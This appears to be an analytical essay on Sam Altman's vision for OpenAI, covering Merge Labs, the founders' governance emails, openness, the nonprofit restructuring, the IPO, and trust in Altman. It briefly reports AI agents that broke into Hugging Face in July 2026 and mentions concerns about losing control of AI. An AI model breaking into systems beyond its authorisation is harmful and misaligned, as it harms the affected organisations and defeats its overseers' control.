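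In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* took this as a statement about jobs, after a year of layoffs. A few days earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had similarly promised people "more capability and agency", and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects automating everything as both unfulfilling and dangerous. Torres thinks the May statement contradicts the merge, but it doesn't have to. "Augment and elevate" is close to "level up", and someone who believes an uploaded person is still a person would call uploading an improvement too. However, Altman no longer volunteers uploading, the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, when he is reassuring the public.

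### Merge Labs

Altman has since helped to start Merge Labs, which is developing a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. This is like the electrode version of the merge, but it doesn't use electrodes. The company launched on January 15, 2026 with $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Among American companies in the field, only Elon Musk's Neuralink had raised more, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*.

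OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names Altman as one of six co-founders, "in a personal capacity". Gao and Wang's *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink* had relayed an August 2025 Financial Times report that he was not expected to invest his own money or take part in daily operations. Talks were still at an early stage then, so the terms may have changed.

OpenAI invested in Merge Labs alongside Bain Capital, the entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, and will work with the company on AI models for scientific research. It did not disclose how much it paid. Waite (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's plan to put AI inside our minds*, reported that OpenAI's investment was the largest, and TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gave the company's value as roughly $850 million. At that value, investors in the $250 million round together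 bought at most about 30% of Merge Labs, and OpenAI's share from the round must be smaller. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs. OpenAI disclosed his role in its announcement but did not say whether he owns shares or had a part in the decision to invest.

The technology is at a very early stage. Electrodes detect the electrical signals of neurons within a few millimetres, and pushing them deeper risks damaging the brain. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres in and still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across, the co-founder Sumner Norman said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. (Ashlee Vance, who wrote the article, had introduced Norman to Altman in 2024.) But ultrasound imaging tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's brain chips* summarised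 an assessment in Nature that this signal is indirect and too slow to read a person's intentions as they form.

Merge Labs hopes to get around this by adding proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more easily. It has not explained how it would add them. Vance presumes it would use gene therapy, and reports that no existing therapy could spread widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At that price, the answer to Torres's question about who gets to merge would be the rich. The first devices might sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain, and later ones outside the head, although R&D World notes that imaging through the skull loses resolution. Merge Labs plans to begin with medical trials.

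Implanted electrodes already work for some patients. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024 so that he could move a cursor by thinking (Vance, *The Merge*, LIFE, 2026). *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that another implant had let a man with the paralysing disease ALS speak through a computer for two years of independent daily use. These devices restore lost abilities, but neither man has merged with an AI in a way that would affect the AI's goals.

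Altman's stated wish for himself is also fairly modest, and amounts to a better way to enter prompts. Landymore's *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* quotes him as saying he would "like to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it". His co-founder Alex Blania is more ambitious. He considers such a device "equally important as AGI itself", because it would widen people's experience and make AI meaningful to them, but he expects the work to take many years. Il Sole 24 Ore's account of the Nature article puts it at decades. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that true high-bandwidth brain interfaces might come by 2035. If he is right about superintelligence and Nature is right about the interfaces, superintelligence will arrive first.

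## Who was to control OpenAI's technology, and who controls it now?

Altman described to Friend a governance board whose members would be elected by "wide swaths of the world", as The New Atlantis quotes him. For guidance, he had been reading James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention, the 1787 meeting that drafted the US constitution. He said that if he weren't involved himself, he would be asking, "Why do these f\*\*\*ers get to decide what happens to me?" In private the year before, he had given a different answer about who should decide.

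### The founders' emails

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a governance structure, and Musk replied to the proposal, "Agree on all." The structure had five people, who were Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide".

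In a November 2015 email, Altman suggested a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email as part of its defence against Musk.

The emails can be reconciled with the profile, because a small group could have run the laboratory until an elected group took over. But neither plan gave the public a vote or set a handover date. Altman also thought in June 2015 that whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". He has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in 2023, and he sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls it.

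### What became of the elected board

OpenAI never created a governing body elected by the public. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit board that appoints the commercial company's directors, but no publicly elected body.

In 2023 Altman told ABC that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions could write a document setting out what AI systems should and shouldn't do, which developers would then follow. His 2016 idea would have given voters' representatives some say in OpenAI's own decisions, whereas this one would leave OpenAI's directors running the company under rules written by governments, as in most regulated industries. In September 2026 he made a similar request to the UN Security Council, calling for global standards and saying that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI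 will slow down*).

OpenAI has consulted the public on a small scale. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules. It also took recommendations from a Nonprofit Commission, which OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* mentions in connection with its charitable plans. The consultations may well have improved the rules, but OpenAI chose the questions and was free to ignore the answers, so the public had much less control than an elected board would have given it.

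The New Atlantis doubted that any democratic process could do what Altman wanted. It imagined a summit in 1712 at which monarchs and peasants decide the future of the steam engine, and asked how much of the industrial revolution they could have foreseen. People can't deliberate well about a technology they haven't seen, and deliberation is slow. This is a strong argument against trying to settle everything in advance, but a weaker one against an elected body that meets regularly and can revise its decisions, which is closer to what Madison's convention produced.

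### Openness

Altman also hoped to prevent a concentration of power by giving the technology away. In December 2015 he told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's AI to surpass human intelligence, but that it would be open source and "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people do. He was more worried about a single AI with nothing to counteract it.

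Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay that quotes the interview, argued that Altman was worrying about the wrong danger. Alexander imagined a race between a careful developer, who tests an AI until he is sure of it, and a careless one, who just wants to finish first. Testing slows the careful developer down, though he might still win by being better at the science. But if he publishes his work, the most careless person in the world can download it, skip the tests, and set the pace for everyone else.

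Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since many people would then have AIs of similar strength. He feared that AI would jump from animal-level to superhuman intelligence within weeks, leaving no time for Altman's many AIs to restrain one another. So far AI has improved over years, with several companies fairly close together, as Altman's argument requires. But control has been harder than Altman assumed in his answer to Levy, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not working for a malicious person.

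The founders partly conceded the point within weeks. On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded them a critical email that linked to Alexander's essay. In a reply that also went to Altman, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup."

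This looks bad beside what Altman had just told Levy. But the founders didn't keep the reservation entirely to themselves. In March 2016 Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, explaining that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later hold back a potentially dangerous technology.

OpenAI's later policy followed Sutskever's email much more closely than Altman's interview. In 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards it offered its main language models as a paid service and kept the models themselves private. Keeping them private also suited OpenAI commercially, so the policy is poor evidence of how much safety mattered. In early 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues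 agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. That August OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, but kept its strongest models closed.

### Why the nonprofit took investors

Computing was still fairly cheap for OpenAI when the profile appeared. A few weeks earlier, Altman had sent Musk proposed terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In June 2017, Sutskever reported that each experiment on the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 was using more than 1,000 processor cores. Experiments on the full five-a-side game would have to be at least ten times larger. The donors had pledged $1 billion in all, but a month later Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would need to grow exponentially every year, and that OpenAI had reason to believe AGI would take less than $10 billion worth of hardware.

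That summer the founders and Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his own email, Musk described a less extreme arrangement, in which he would "unequivocally have initial control" but this would change quickly, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-member board. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe he would give up control. They told him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

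OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. According to a draft reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI has published, OpenAI saw no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity", and the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

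OpenAI did need money. Musk himself wrote in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". But it needed billions only because it meant to build AGI itself, ahead of Google if possible. A nonprofit that studied safety or advised governments could have lived on donations. In January 2018 Brockman was still urging his colleagues to try their best to stay a nonprofit, because he saw "the moral high ground" as their biggest tool.

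### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business for private gain. The emails give his claim some support. In September 2017 he told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", but eighteen months later OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

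OpenAI replies that Musk also wanted a for-profit company, registered one in September 2017, and left when he couldn't get control. He later founded a competitor. OpenAI also says that it sent him an advance copy of the 2019 announcement, and that he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

Musk's claims failed on May 18, 2026, because he had filed them too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The emails suggest that Musk objected more to losing control than to profit. That makes him a less credible witness to the founding ideals, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed them, because a charity owes its mission to the public, not to individual donors.

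### The board fires Altman

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, by then its largest investor, unless the board resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. In March 2024 a law firm's review for the new board concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

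One can blame the old board for this, since it gave the staff very little explanation. But the episode also showed that the nonprofit's legal control gave it little power when the staff and the main investor opposed the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make the researchers stay, and without them the nonprofit would have had little left to control.

### The 2025 restructuring

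In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business and make the nonprofit a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, negotiated for most of a year and obtained 20 concessions. OpenAI completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025.

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. At the closing, the Foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

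*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, calls the outcome a substantial improvement but still contrary to the charitable mission. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and the nonprofit Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On other matters, such as lobbying, the mission has no such priority. Until 2025, OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't cover it. The Foundation now has no special right over AGI beyond its power over safety decisions and directors.

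The Foundation's independence is doubtful because almost the same people sat on its board and the company's. At first Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's, and a second was due to join him within a year. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain replies that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means nothing.

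Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If all ordinary shares count, the Foundation had 26% of the votes in October 2025, so the other owners would have needed about 90% of theirs to remove a director without its support. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board through a special "Class N" share. But it would lose the votes that protect its directors from removal.

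In July 2026 OpenAI named the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI would probably not have picked him if it wanted a compliant committee. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify, and it would be sensible to judge his committee the same way.

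### The nonprofit's money

The restructuring abolished the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit would once have received everything above those caps, but investors now keep their full share even if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI points to the nonprofit's warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Without the details of the warrant and the old caps, outsiders can't work out whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

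The warrant's target, a tenfold rise in 15 years, means growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could also bias the Foundation towards speed over safety when it decides whether to release a model.

The OpenAI Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks the sum down into $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more, as of the end of 2025. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 0.025% of its wealth. It had held the new shares for only two months, so later years will be a fairer basis for judging its giving. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making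 society more resilient to AI, but in late 2025 it had not said when it would spend the money.

### Going public

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave a different reason. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both reasons could be true, and the delay alone can't show which mattered more.

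OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected.

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this one, when it had to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business". Aguilar and Bracy warn investors about the same structure, in which a charity that must put its mission above the share price controls the company. Their coalition wants the US securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses more. Aguilar and Bracy also reported in July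 that California's attorney general was still investigating OpenAI.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law professor Lévesque (2026) argues that investors have little to fear. After comparing OpenAI with Google and Anthropic, Lévesque concludes that, whatever their legal form, they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". The end of the profit caps and of the nonprofit's claim to AGI supports this view. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence against it, but they were short, and a company afraid of lawsuits or regulation might also have paused. A better test would be a safety decision that cost shareholders a great deal and that no government had demanded.

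### Trust in Altman

Altman's colleagues had raised doubts about him long before The New Yorker published its investigation of him in April 2026. In their September 2017 email refusing Musk, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they hadn't been able to "fully trust your judgments". They didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also praised him for standing his ground against Musk when they had been ready to ignore the question of control. Six years later Sutskever voted to fire Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest.

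Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that he wanted his science-fiction future "for all of us", a promise about who will benefit. In 2016 he had asked who gets to decide. In November 2026, according to Axios, he spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, after a report that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Keeping humans in charge still requires someone to choose which humans. At OpenAI they are the directors of a nonprofit, whom the public did not elect.
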